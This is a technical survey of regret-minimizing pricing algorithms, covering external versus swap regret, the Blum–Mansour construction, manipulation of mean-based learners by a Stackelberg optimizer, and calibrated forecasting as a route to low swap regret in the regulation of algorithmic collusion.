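The hotel charges 200 on busy days and 100 on quiet days, and earns 62.5 on average. The best fixed price would have earned 57.5, so the hotel's external regret is negative. But the hotel itself would have earned more with lower prices. Charging 150 would have earned it 10 more on each busy day, and charging 80 would have earned it 5 more on each quiet day, so its swap regret is 7.5.

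An outsider could find this without knowing anything about the calendar, by sorting the days by the price the hotel charged and checking, for each group, whether another price would have earned more. Hartline takes this idea from work with Camara and Johnsen in 2020. An agent that uses different actions in different rounds reveals that it had some information about those rounds, and vanishing swap regret means it made full use of the information it revealed.

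Swap regret does not reveal information that the agent never acts on. A hotel that charged 100 every day would have no swap regret, although 80 would have been better for it and its guests on quiet days. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this gap. They also accept that a seller can behave as if its costs were higher than they are. They compare both gaps to existing collusion law, under which courts do not try to work out what a seller was thinking.

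Low swap regret also seems to be the right standard for a regulator to require. If each seller receives some private information, which may overlap with its rivals' information, and best-responds to what it knows, the outcomes that sellers can reach are exactly the correlated equilibria. Under a stricter standard, the regulator would therefore sometimes punish sellers who had merely read the same demand forecast. Requiring only low external regret, however, would permit outcomes that no shared information can explain. The pattern of sixes and twos is one such outcome, because a seller who knew that its rival was charging 6 today would charge 5.

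Hartline defines competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret, which avoids having to judge a seller's intent. In some markets, if one seller commits to a high price, its rivals raise theirs part of the way and all the sellers earn more than in equilibrium. It is debatable whether the first seller is colluding, and its prices look just like those of a seller who charges too much out of ignorance. Under Hartline's definition, both are uncompetitive, while a rival who best-responds to them is competitive.

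### When the choice of regret matters

An agent with only two actions does not need the stronger test of swap regret. Besides keeping its actions as they are, there are three ways to replace them: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. Always playing the first changes only the rounds in which the agent played the second, and vice versa, so the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules. If external regret vanishes, swap regret must therefore vanish too. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) use this argument in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* to show that external regret can vanish without swap regret vanishing only when there are three or more actions.

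Internal regret goes to zero exactly when swap regret does, so the choice between them matters only when the record is finite and the list of actions is long. Suppose a seller uses 15 prices equally often, and for each one, some other price would have earned 0.1 more per day on the days it was used. Replacing one price with its better alternative would add less than 0.007 per day on average, while replacing all 15 would add 0.1. With a threshold of 0.01, this seller would pass a test of internal regret but fail a test of swap regret.

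Swap regret is the better objective here because it also measures how far play is from equilibrium. Blum and Mansour show in *From External to Internal Regret* that if no player's swap regret exceeds $R$ over $T$ rounds, no player could gain more than $R/T$ per round by departing from the joint pattern of play.

### The Blum–Mansour construction

Blum and Mansour's main contribution is a way to turn any algorithm with low external regret, such as multiplicative weights, into one with low swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its $k$ actions. The copy for action $i$ only has to ensure that no other action would have done much better in the rounds when the agent played $i$. Each round has four steps.

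1. Every copy recommends a mix of actions. Copy $i$ recommends the probabilities $q_i$, which may put weight on any action, not only on $i$.
2. The agent writes these recommendations into a matrix $Q$, with one row for each copy.
3. It finds probabilities $p$ that satisfy $p = pQ$, and draws its action from $p$.
4. When it learns the payoffs $u$ that all the actions would have earned, it multiplies them by $p_i$ and passes the result to copy $i$.

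The probabilities $p$ form a stationary distribution of the matrix. Suppose a token moves among the actions at random, and row $i$ gives the probabilities of its next move when it is at action $i$. If the token's position has distribution $p$, it still has distribution $p$ after one more move. Every such matrix has at least one stationary distribution, and a computer can find one by solving a set of linear equations.

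When $p = pQ$, drawing an action directly from $p$ is equivalent to picking copy $i$ with probability $p_i$ and drawing an action from that copy's distribution. The probability of picking a copy therefore equals the probability of playing the action assigned to it.

A round with two actions shows why this matters. The construction isn't needed for two actions, but using only two keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose the copy for "low price" recommends low with probability 0.8 and high with 0.2, while the copy for "high price" recommends low with 0.6 and high with 0.4. The stationary distribution is 0.75 for low and 0.25 for high, since $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75$. Suppose also that the low price earns 4 in this round and the high price earns 2.

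| | Share of the feedback | Payoffs passed on (low, high) | Earned by its own recommendation | Earned by always recommending low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy for low | 0.75 | 3, 1.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Copy for high | 0.25 | 1, 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 4, 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

The agent's expected earnings are $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 2 = 3.5$, equal to the two copies' combined earnings. The copies' regrets for not recommending low are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to what the agent would have gained by replacing high with low, $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$.

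Averaging the recommendations instead would break this link. The agent would play low with probability 0.7 and earn 3.4, but the copies' accounts would add up to 3.48. Each copy could then have low regret according to its own account while the agent earned 0.08 less than the accounts' total in every round of this kind, and the copies' guarantees would not limit the cumulative shortfall.

The general proof is the same sum with letters. If each copy has external regret of at most $r$ per round, then for copy $i$ and any replacement $f(i)$,

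$$\sum_{t} p_i^t\,(q_i^t\cdot u^t) \;\ge\; \sum_t p_i^t\,u^t_{f(i)} - rT$$

Adding these inequalities over all $k$ copies gives $\sum_t p^tQ^t u^t$ on the left, which is the agent's total payoff because $p^tQ^t = p^t$. The right side is the payoff the agent would have had under the rule $f$, minus $krT$. The agent's swap regret per round is therefore at most $kr$, whatever the other players do.

The construction also works with bandit feedback if the copies run a suitable bandit algorithm, but it needs more rounds than minimizing external regret does. Later work improves on it in particular settings. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues) gives a reduction that does not require a finite list of actions. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) shows that swap regret grows much more slowly when all players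 use the Blum–Mansour algorithm.

### When every agent complies

Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proved versions of the convergence to correlated equilibrium. The result holds for any number of agents, and no agent needs to know the others' payoffs or algorithms.

How much low swap regret helps buyers depends on the market's equilibria. Hartline, Long and Zhang analyze a market with differentiated products, in which each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers would earn more by colluding on prices of about 0.60 and 0.66, but each could then gain by undercutting the other, so both would have swap regret.

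The guarantee can fail if the list of prices is badly chosen. If the sellers in the five-price market could charge only 2 or 6, both charging 6 would be an equilibrium, because a seller could undercut only by dropping to 2, which would earn it 2 instead of 3. Two sellers with no swap regret could then stay at 6 forever. Calculating regret against every price a seller could reasonably have charged, including prices its program never considers, fixes this problem.

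Agents cycling forever is less of a worry in price games with a single correlated equilibrium. If that equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 2 every day, the share of days with any other price must go to zero as the record approaches it.

Low swap regret has a further advantage in some of the harder games, where players randomize at equilibrium. *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, by Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider, studies symmetric zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options. Two copies of the same algorithm start in the same state and play each other. If the algorithm has vanishing swap regret, then in almost all such games both copies play close to the Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

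Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference between external and swap regret. Suppose both players always make the same move, and each of the three moves comes up a third of the time. Every round is a tie, and no fixed move would have done better, so neither player has external regret. But both have swap regret, because each would have won the rounds where they played rock by playing paper instead. In the game's only correlated equilibrium, the players choose independently, playing each move with probability one third. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, two copies of multiplicative weights circled this equilibrium without approaching it, while two copies of the Blum–Mansour algorithm converged to it.

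Identical copies must settle down if their swap regret vanishes. Let $x_t$ be the probability that each copy puts on rock in round $t$. The copies draw independently, so both play rock with probability $x_t^2$. Vanishing swap regret forces the average of $x_t$ towards 1/3 and the average of $x_t^2$ towards 1/9, their equilibrium values. The average of the squares equals the square of the average only if $x_t$ does not vary, so $x_t$ has to be close to 1/3 in nearly every round.

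Paes Leme and colleagues showed that the result fails if the copies start in different states, if the game is not symmetric, or if the algorithm has only low external regret. Price competition is also not zero-sum, since sellers can gain together at the buyer's expense. For pricing agents, the theorem is therefore mainly evidence that swap regret stabilises learning in a way that external regret does not.

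### Resistance to manipulation

The second guarantee concerns an agent whose opponent does not comply. Deng and colleagues consider a learner and an opponent, called the optimizer, who knows how the learner works and plans around it. They compare what the optimizer can get with the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get by publicly committing to one strategy, possibly a randomized one, and letting the learner best-respond. They prove that, except in some degenerate games, the optimizer can get almost this much against any learner with low external regret. It plays its best commitment in every round, and the learner finds the best response on its own.

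The optimizer can earn more against many ordinary algorithms. Deng and colleagues give the following game as an example, with their small variable payoff set to 0.01 here. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it cannot get this outcome by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half of the time, the learner prefers Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom half of the time or less, the optimizer averages at most zero when the learner plays Right and gets exactly zero when the learner plays Left. So the Stackelberg value is zero.

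Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Mean-based learners behave nearly the same way but switch actions more gradually. The optimizer plays Top for 1,000 rounds, then Bottom for 1,000.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 1,010 | 0 | −990 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −990 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half the learner plays Left because it is slightly ahead. Ten rounds into the second half, Left loses its lead and the learner moves to Right. It stays there until the end because Mid has to make up the thousand points it lost in the first half. The optimizer collects 2 in each of about 990 rounds, an average of almost 1 per round over the whole game instead of zero.

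The learner ends with no external regret, because it earned nothing in total and would have earned no more by playing only Mid or only Right. But its swap regret is about 0.5 per round, because Mid would have earned 1 more in every round in which the learner played Right.

A learner with low swap regret avoids the trap because it evaluates each action using only the rounds in which it played that action. In the Blum–Mansour algorithm, the copy for Right receives almost no feedback during the first half, since the agent hardly ever plays Right then. When the agent moves to Right, that copy has almost no old losses recorded for Mid. It soon learns that Mid is better, and the optimizer starts losing 2 per round. An algorithm that stores only the total payoff of each action cannot do this. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that no such algorithm can guarantee low swap regret in general, because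 the guarantee requires taking into account the order in which payoffs arrived.

The proof that low swap regret is enough takes only a few lines. We group the rounds by the learner's action and consider the mix of moves the optimizer made in each group. If the learner has no swap regret, its action in each group was a best response to that mix. The optimizer could therefore have committed to the same mix from the start, so its average payoff in the group is at most the Stackelberg value. Since this holds for every group, it also holds for the optimizer's average payoff over all rounds.

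Hartline shows that if the learner has a small swap regret of $r$ per round, the optimizer can earn at most the Stackelberg value plus $Cr$, where the constant $C$ depends on the game and can be very large. Hartline gives a game in which the optimizer earns 1 if the learner plays a certain action and nothing otherwise, and playing that action lowers the learner's payoff by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. The Stackelberg value of this game is zero, but the optimizer can earn 1 per round against a learner that tolerates a regret of $\epsilon$.

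*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that if an algorithm does not guarantee low swap regret, an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in some game. The proof takes a sequence of payoffs on which the algorithm has a total swap regret of $R$ and uses it to construct a game in which the optimizer gains $R/2$. So with one learner and one optimizer, an algorithm with low external regret resists manipulation in every game if and only if it has low swap regret. Games in which players hold private information or make several moves in sequence need stronger conditions.

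### Manipulating an ordinary pricing algorithm

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a market in which one seller runs any ordinary mean-based algorithm and only the other schemes. This example addresses two objections that defenders of external regret could raise, that Deng and colleagues' game does not involve prices and that the high-price patterns in the previous section needed two sellers to follow a schedule together.

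The sellers have no costs and can charge 0, 1, 2 or 3, though charging 0 is never worthwhile. Buyers differ in how much they like each product, and every buyer buys from one of the two sellers. The table gives the average profits of sellers 1 and 2, leaving out some tiny adjustments.

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.872, 0.385 |
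| 2 | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In equilibrium both sellers charge 2, and no correlated equilibrium is more profitable. Seller 2 uses the mean-based algorithm. Seller 1 charges 1 for $T$ rounds and then 3 for another $1.1T$ rounds.

Let $T$ be 1,000. In the first phase, seller 2's best price is 1, which earns 0.385 per round. A price of 3 earns very slightly less because of one of the tiny adjustments, and a price of 2 earns only 0.30. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are 385 for the prices 1 and 3 and 300 for the price 2.

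When seller 1 switches to a price of 3, seller 2's best response is a price of 2, which now earns 1.23 per round, while a price of 3 earns 1.155. But a price of 2 starts 85 points behind a price of 3 and gains only 0.075 per round, so it would need about 1,133 rounds to catch up. Seller 2's algorithm therefore moves from 1 to 3 almost immediately and stays there for the rest of the 1,100-round second phase.

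| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 2,644.5 | 1,655.5 |
| Total profit if both always charged 2 | 2,583 | 1,617 |
| Best fixed price in hindsight | 3, earning 2,644.5 | 3, earning 1,655.5 |
| External regret per round | 0 | 0 |
| Swap regret per round | 0.074 | 0.039 |

Both sellers earn more than in equilibrium, and neither has external regret. They do have swap regret, because seller 1 would have earned more by charging 2 in the first phase, and seller 2 by charging 2 in the second.

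The harm in this market is small. Each seller earns about 2.4% more than in equilibrium, and buyers pay 2.05 on average instead of 2, because the low prices in the first phase offset most of the high prices that follow. The strategy also depends on precise timing, since seller 2's algorithm would have begun to undercut if the second phase had lasted about 35 rounds longer. Seller 1 has to know the market and the kind of algorithm it faces, and must first give up profit for nearly half of the game.

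The example is still a strong argument about criteria, though. Seller 2's developer picked a standard algorithm with a proven guarantee. Seller 1 could show a regulator who checked external regret that no fixed price would have earned it more. The defence of ordinary algorithms holds only if both sellers use them, and a regulator cannot determine whether they do by testing external regret. If both sellers had to show low swap regret, this outcome would be impossible, because their joint play would have to approach a correlated equilibrium.

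### More than two players

The first guarantee holds for any number of agents, but the second does not. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gave an early sign of this by studying one optimizer and several learners with low regret. With two learners, the optimizer may not even be able to secure the Stackelberg value, if that value is calculated assuming the learners respond to its commitment with a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The learners may instead reach a correlated equilibrium, and the optimizer can count only on what it would earn in one.

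Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that the protection against manipulation can also fail. Their motivating case is an online marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. They call the algorithms jointly non-manipulable if the owner can earn no more by adapting its play over time than by choosing one fixed strategy, whatever the owner's goals are. Low swap regret for every seller is not enough to make the algorithms jointly non-manipulable.

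The two-player proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. This step fails when there are two learners, because the optimizer's payoff then depends on the pair of actions they choose. Low swap regret makes each learner's action a good response on average over all the rounds in which it played that action, but the other learner may have played several different actions in those rounds. The action need not be a good response in the rounds when one particular pair occurred. Even if the learners draw their actions separately in each round, their actions can still be correlated across rounds because both learners react to the same history, and an optimizer that keeps changing its play can help shape that correlation.

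Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that do provide joint protection. The learners steer their average play towards outcomes in which the optimizer plays a fixed strategy and the learners are in Nash equilibrium among themselves, or towards mixtures of such outcomes. No learner has swap regret in any of these. The optimizer's average payoff from a mixture cannot exceed its payoff from its best outcome in that mixture, which it can obtain by playing a fixed strategy, so it gains nothing by adapting.

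The drawback is that the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that a different design would not avoid this difficulty. Any efficient set of algorithms with low external regret and joint protection would yield an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists think does not exist.

Sellers face a further difficulty because each learner has to know the other learners' payoffs and all of them have to follow the same protocol. If one defects, the others can keep their own low swap regret with an extended version of the algorithm, but they lose the joint protection. The approach therefore no longer meets Hartline's requirement that a seller be able to comply alone. It would also require competitors to agree on how to set their prices, and Collina and colleagues note that the law often restricts what competitors in a marketplace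 may share with one another.

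## The case for calibrated forecasts

A developer can also split the agent into two parts. One part forecasts what the rival will charge, and the other charges the price that would earn the most if the forecast were right. Foster and Vohra (1997) proved in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that such an agent has low swap regret if its forecasts are calibrated, so the developer only has to make sure that they are.

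### From calibration to low swap regret

The first section gave the argument for days that share a single forecast. Foster and Vohra's proof groups the days by the price charged, which may be the best response to several forecasts. In the five-price market, one such group is all the days on which a seller charged 5. If 5 is the best price against each forecast on those days, it is also the best against any weighted average of them, because a price's expected profit against the average is the weighted average of its expected profits against the individual forecasts. With calibrated forecasts, the rival's actual prices on those days match such an average, so no other price would have earned more.

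Suppose the seller forecast that the rival would certainly charge 6 on 100 of these days, and gave an even chance of 6 or 2 on another 200. The best price against either forecast is 5. If the forecasts are calibrated, the rival charged 6 on 200 of the 300 days and 2 on the other 100. Against those prices, 5 earns an average of 10/3 a day and the next best price, 4, earns 8/3. The same argument applies to every other price the seller used, so its swap regret is zero.

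Real forecasts are only approximately calibrated. For a yes-or-no event and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hu and Wu (2024) show in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that an agent that best-responds to the forecasts has swap regret per round of at most twice the calibration error per round. Conversely, if no agent that best-responds to the forecasts has swap regret, whatever its payoffs, then the forecasts are calibrated.

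A seller of this kind could not have produced the pattern of sixes and twos, because 6 is never a best response. Calibration is needed to rule out a similar pattern with 5. Suppose both sellers charge 5 on two fifths of days and 2 on the rest. Each earns 1.6 a day and has no external regret. But a best-responding seller charges 5 only when its forecast gives the rival at least a 20% chance of charging 6. The rival never does, so the forecasts that led the seller to charge 5 would be badly calibrated.

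If both sellers are calibrated best-responders, neither ever charges 6, so forecasts that justify charging 5 must become rare. Once prices of 5 are rare, the same argument applies to 4 and then to 3. It also rules out the pattern of 3 and 21 that Nisan and Zerah found in the logit market. There, a seller would charge 21 only if it forecast that its rival might charge about 24 or more, and the rival never did.

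This works only if both sellers comply. Maiti and colleagues construct a record in which one seller has no swap regret and the other only has no external regret. Whenever the first seller charges $x$, its rival charges slightly more than $x$ half the time and $x/2$ the rest of the time. Ignoring costs, the first seller earns $x/2$ on average. To win every sale, it would have to charge just under $x/2$, which would earn no more, so it has no reason to cut its price even with a perfectly calibrated forecast. If the first seller's prices follow a suitable distribution, its rival has no external regret, and both earn a profit.

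Calibration does not determine which correlated equilibrium players reach either. Foster and Vohra proved that in almost every game, calibrated players can end up at any correlated equilibrium. Calibrated sellers could therefore keep charging high prices in a market where doing so is a correlated equilibrium.

The average of the rival's past prices is not, in general, a calibrated forecast. Best-responding to it means choosing the price that would have earned the highest total profit so far, which is the same as following the leader. Foster and Vohra discuss a game, due to Lloyd Shapley, in which two players using this rule cycle through six outcomes, staying longer at each one than at the last. The players' record never comes close to the only correlated equilibrium that uses just those six outcomes.

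### One forecaster for many agents

The Blum–Mansour construction uses the agent's payoffs, so every agent has to run its own copy. A calibrated forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, therefore consider public forecasts that agents simply trust, including agents too unsophisticated to run a learning algorithm. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) calls this "prediction as a service". For example, a retailer with a hundred shops that have different costs could use one forecaster of a competitor's price for all of them. If one shop's costs changed, that shop would only need to recalculate its best price.

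As with low regret, a single developer can guarantee calibration whatever the other players do, if its forecaster randomises. An adversary could make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points if the forecaster were predictable.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster picks from a fixed list of forecasts, treating each as an action, and its loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 30%, replacing every 30% with 40% would have reduced the average loss on those days by 0.01. If an algorithm has no internal regret over the list, no such replacement would have reduced its loss, so its forecasts are calibrated. The forecaster is therefore a regret-minimising algorithm whose actions are forecasts instead of prices.

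Calibration also protects an agent against manipulation by a single rival, because it leads to low swap regret. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) show that the rival can still learn to earn its Stackelberg value without knowing the agent's payoffs. How quickly it learns depends on how fast the agent's forecasts adapt. They therefore design a forecaster that is calibrated over every stretch of rounds, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the stretch's length.

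Calibration is also attractive because anyone with a log of a seller's forecasts can compare them with the rival's actual prices, without knowing the seller's costs or demand. But this comparison tests only the forecasts, not the prices the seller chose in response. Two sellers following the pattern of sixes and twos could predict each other's price correctly every morning, and so be perfectly calibrated, yet still charge 6 on the days of sixes. To detect this, an auditor would have to check whether each price was the best response to its forecast, which requires knowing the sellers' payoffs.

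### Ties, vague forecasts and several rivals

The proof assumes that the seller always charges the same price after the same forecast. Foster and Vohra use matching pennies to show what can go wrong without this assumption. In this game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads every round, so heads and tails are equally good replies, and both play heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and every move is a best response, but the player who wants the coins to differ loses every round. A fixed rule for breaking ties solves this.

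Near-ties are harder to deal with, because a tiny change in the forecast can change the best response completely. In the five-price market, if the rival charges either 6 or 2, the best price jumps from 2 to 5 as the chance of a 6 passes 25%. In an example that is essentially Roth and Shi's, an event occurs only on odd days, and the forecaster gives it a 49% chance on odd days and 51% on even days. An agent that bets on the event whenever its chance is at least 50% loses every bet. Yet the forecasts are always within one percentage point of a constant 50%, which would have been perfectly calibrated. A second agent, which bets whenever the chance is at least 49%, bets every day and has no swap regret.

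One remedy is for agents to respond smoothly, choosing at random with probabilities that change gradually with the forecast. Forecasters then need only a smoothed form of calibration, which they can achieve without randomising. Roth and Shi note that players who respond this way converge to Nash equilibrium, but that known methods do not achieve smooth calibration any faster.

Calibrated forecasts can also be vague, like those of the seller in the first section, who forecast "one third" every morning. In that example the vagueness hurts only the seller. The seller earns 5/3 a day instead of the 7/3 it would earn with perfect forecasts, and the buyer pays the same in both cases.

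A seller with several rivals needs to forecast their joint behaviour. Suppose two rivals each charge 6 on half of days and 2 on the other half. If they choose the same days for 6, a price of 5 wins the sale on half of all days, but if they alternate, it never wins because one rival is always charging 2. A separate forecast for each rival of "6 with probability one half" is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the seller cannot use these forecasts to distinguish them. With 15 possible prices and four rivals, there are 50,625 joint outcomes to forecast.

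### How fast forecasts become calibrated

Most results on how fast calibration error shrinks concern the simplest case, a yes-or-no event. They bound the total error over $T$ rounds, called the $\ell_1$ calibration error, which is $T$ times the measure defined in the first section.

In 1998 Foster and Vohra described a forecaster whose total error over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains where this rate comes from. A forecaster that uses a grid of $m$ probabilities has a rounding error of about $T/m$, because the right forecast may lie between grid points. Chance and learning add an error of about $\sqrt{mT}$, which grows with $m$ because each forecast is used in fewer rounds. The two errors balance at $m \approx T^{1/3}$, where each is about $T^{2/3}$.

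Nobody improved on this rate for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) did so in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They analysed a game on a row of cells, adapted from one that Qiao and Valiant had introduced to prove a lower bound of $T^{0.528}$. Each cell represents a range of probabilities. A plus in a cell means that the event has happened more often than forecast in that range, and a minus means that it has happened less often. In each round, one player picks an empty cell. The other player may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, and then places a sign in the cell.

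Erasing a sign corresponds to correcting an old error. Suppose the event has happened on more than 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and its true chance today is 30%. Forecasting 60% again brings the frequency on those days back towards 60%. Dagan and colleagues found a way to place signs that leaves at most about $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of them after $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, for some small $\epsilon > 0$. They proved that a forecaster can therefore keep its total error to at most about $T^{2/3-\epsilon/18}$. They also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, which holds even if the adversary never sees the forecasts.

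Their proof showed that such a forecaster exists, but it gave no practical way to run it and did not specify $\epsilon$. Zhang's paper, from July 2026, gives the first efficient forecaster to beat $T^{2/3}$. "Efficient" means that its running time grows as a power of $T$, about $T^{7/2}$, or around $10^{14}$ steps for 10,000 rounds. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. They used a simpler strategy for placing signs and needed fewer copies of the game, but their proof also shows only that the forecaster exists.

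These advances matter more for theory than for pricing. Ignoring constants, the average error after a million rounds is 1% at the classical rate and 0.95% with the new exponent. Under the lower bound, an error of about 0.18% could still be possible, but that is worse than the 0.1% given by $\sqrt{T}$, the usual rate for regret.

### Easier targets and what they guarantee

Since no forecaster can make its $\ell_1$ error grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$, researchers have looked for other requirements that still help a decision-maker. The table compares them for yes-or-no events, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors.

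| Requirement | Guarantee for an agent that trusts the forecasts | Total error over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ calibration | Low swap regret, whatever its payoffs | Between $T^{0.544}$ and $T^{0.663}$ |
| Distance from calibration | None if it best-responds exactly | At most $2\sqrt{T}+1$ |
| U-calibration | Low external regret, whatever its payoffs | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Calibration decision loss | Low swap regret, whatever its payoffs | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ |
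| KL-calibration | Low swap regret, at a faster rate if its payoffs are smooth | $T^{1/3}$ |
| Soft-binned decision loss | Low swap regret if it rounds the forecasts first | A measure of existing forecasts |

In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, Qiao and Zheng (2024) measure **distance from calibration**, the total amount the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. They prove that a forecaster can keep it to about $\sqrt{T}$, but their method requires solving an enormous game. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) achieves the bound in its title with a short algorithm that doesn't randomise. The weakness of this measure is that the forecasts in the example of 49% and 51% count as almost perfectly calibrated, even though one agent loses every bet.

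*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much weaker requirement than calibration, which is that no agent could have done better by responding every day to the event's overall frequency. This is necessary and sufficient for every agent to have low external regret. Suppose a forecaster says 25% before every dry day and 75% before every wet day, and there are equally many of each. Hu and Wu point out that these forecasts have no U-calibration error, although they are always 25 points off. An agent whose loss is the squared gap between its action and the outcome (0 for dry, 1 for wet) would play 0.25 and 0.75 and lose 1/16 a day. Playing 0.5 every day would lose 1/4, so the agent has no external regret, but it could have avoided all losses by replacing 0.25 with 0 and 0.75 with 1. U-calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that pricing agents will have low swap regret,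 which was the reason for using calibrated forecasts.

Some agents could get regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ by running their own learning algorithm, so they may not want to rely on a U-calibrated forecaster. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* examines whether a single forecaster could give every agent the best regret rate possible for its own payoffs.

Roth and Shi showed that forecasts can give every agent low swap regret without being fully calibrated. For a yes-or-no event, each action is the best response to forecasts in one interval, so forecasts only have to be right on average over each interval, not at every value. A grid with spacing $\epsilon$ has at most about $1/\epsilon^2$ intervals, and the forecasting algorithm's error grows only with the logarithm of their number. Total swap regret is then about $\sqrt{T}$ times the number of actions.

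Hu and Wu removed the dependence on the number of actions. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain per round if each forecast were replaced with how often the event actually happened when that forecast was given. Suppose the forecasts of rain are 40% and 60%, and the actual frequencies are 20% and 80%. The average calibration error is 0.2, but an agent that carries an umbrella when rain is at least 50% likely loses nothing, because it would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts. Some other agents would lose something, and the calibration decision loss is the largest such loss.

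This measure can be small when the $\ell_1$ error is not, because each agent is affected by only a few of the errors. If the forecaster uses $m$ forecasts about equally often, the observed frequency for each typically differs from the forecast by about $\sqrt{m/T}$ by chance. The $\ell_1$ error includes all of these gaps, but an agent that switches between two actions at a threshold loses only when the forecast and the frequency lie on opposite sides of it. Only about a fraction $\sqrt{m/T}$ of the forecasts are close enough to the threshold for this to happen, so the agent loses about $m/T$ per round. With $m = \sqrt{T}$, both this loss and the rounding error are about $1/\sqrt{T}$. An agent with more actions loses at most twice as much as the worst-off agent with a single threshold.

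**KL-calibration** measures the gap between each forecast and the actual frequency by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises misplaced confidence near 0% or 100% especially heavily. In *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025) proved that some forecaster keeps the total of these gaps to about $T^{1/3}$. Agents that act on its forecasts have a swap regret of about $T^{1/3}$ if their best attainable payoff varies smoothly with the probability of the event, and about $T^{2/3}$ otherwise. A seller with a short list of prices is in the second group, because its best attainable profit has a kink wherever its best price changes.

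All these guarantees concern forecasts as they are made, but a user may also want to check a forecaster on past data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) shows that this is impossible for agents that best-respond exactly, because no measure that bounds their swap regret can approach zero on samples from calibrated forecasters. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster draws its forecasts from anywhere between one third and two thirds. Every forecast in a finite sample is different, so with hindsight an agent could replace each one with the actual outcome. Samples of any size therefore show substantial swap regret, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

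Their solution is to have the agent round each forecast to a grid before responding. The soft-binned decision loss applies Hu and Wu's measure to the rounded forecasts. It uses a finer grid when the forecasts are good and a coarser one when they are bad, so that the rounding error roughly matches the measured error. The agent's swap regret is at most four times this measure, and $T$ samples estimate the measure to within about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is close to the best possible. For the best earlier measure with a comparable guarantee, the estimation error was about $T^{-1/3}$. In experiments, the new measure also tracked swap regret in cases where a rival measure that allows only order-preserving corrections to the forecasts did not.

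### The cost of forecasting many outcomes

The classical method minimises swap regret over a grid of all possible forecasts, which is very slow when there are more than two outcomes, as in a price forecast. A seller that assigns probabilities to a rival's 15 possible prices in steps of 10% has 1,961,256 forecasts to choose from. With $d$ outcomes, the method needs about $(1/\epsilon)^d$ rounds to reach an average error of $\epsilon$, up to a constant in the exponent.

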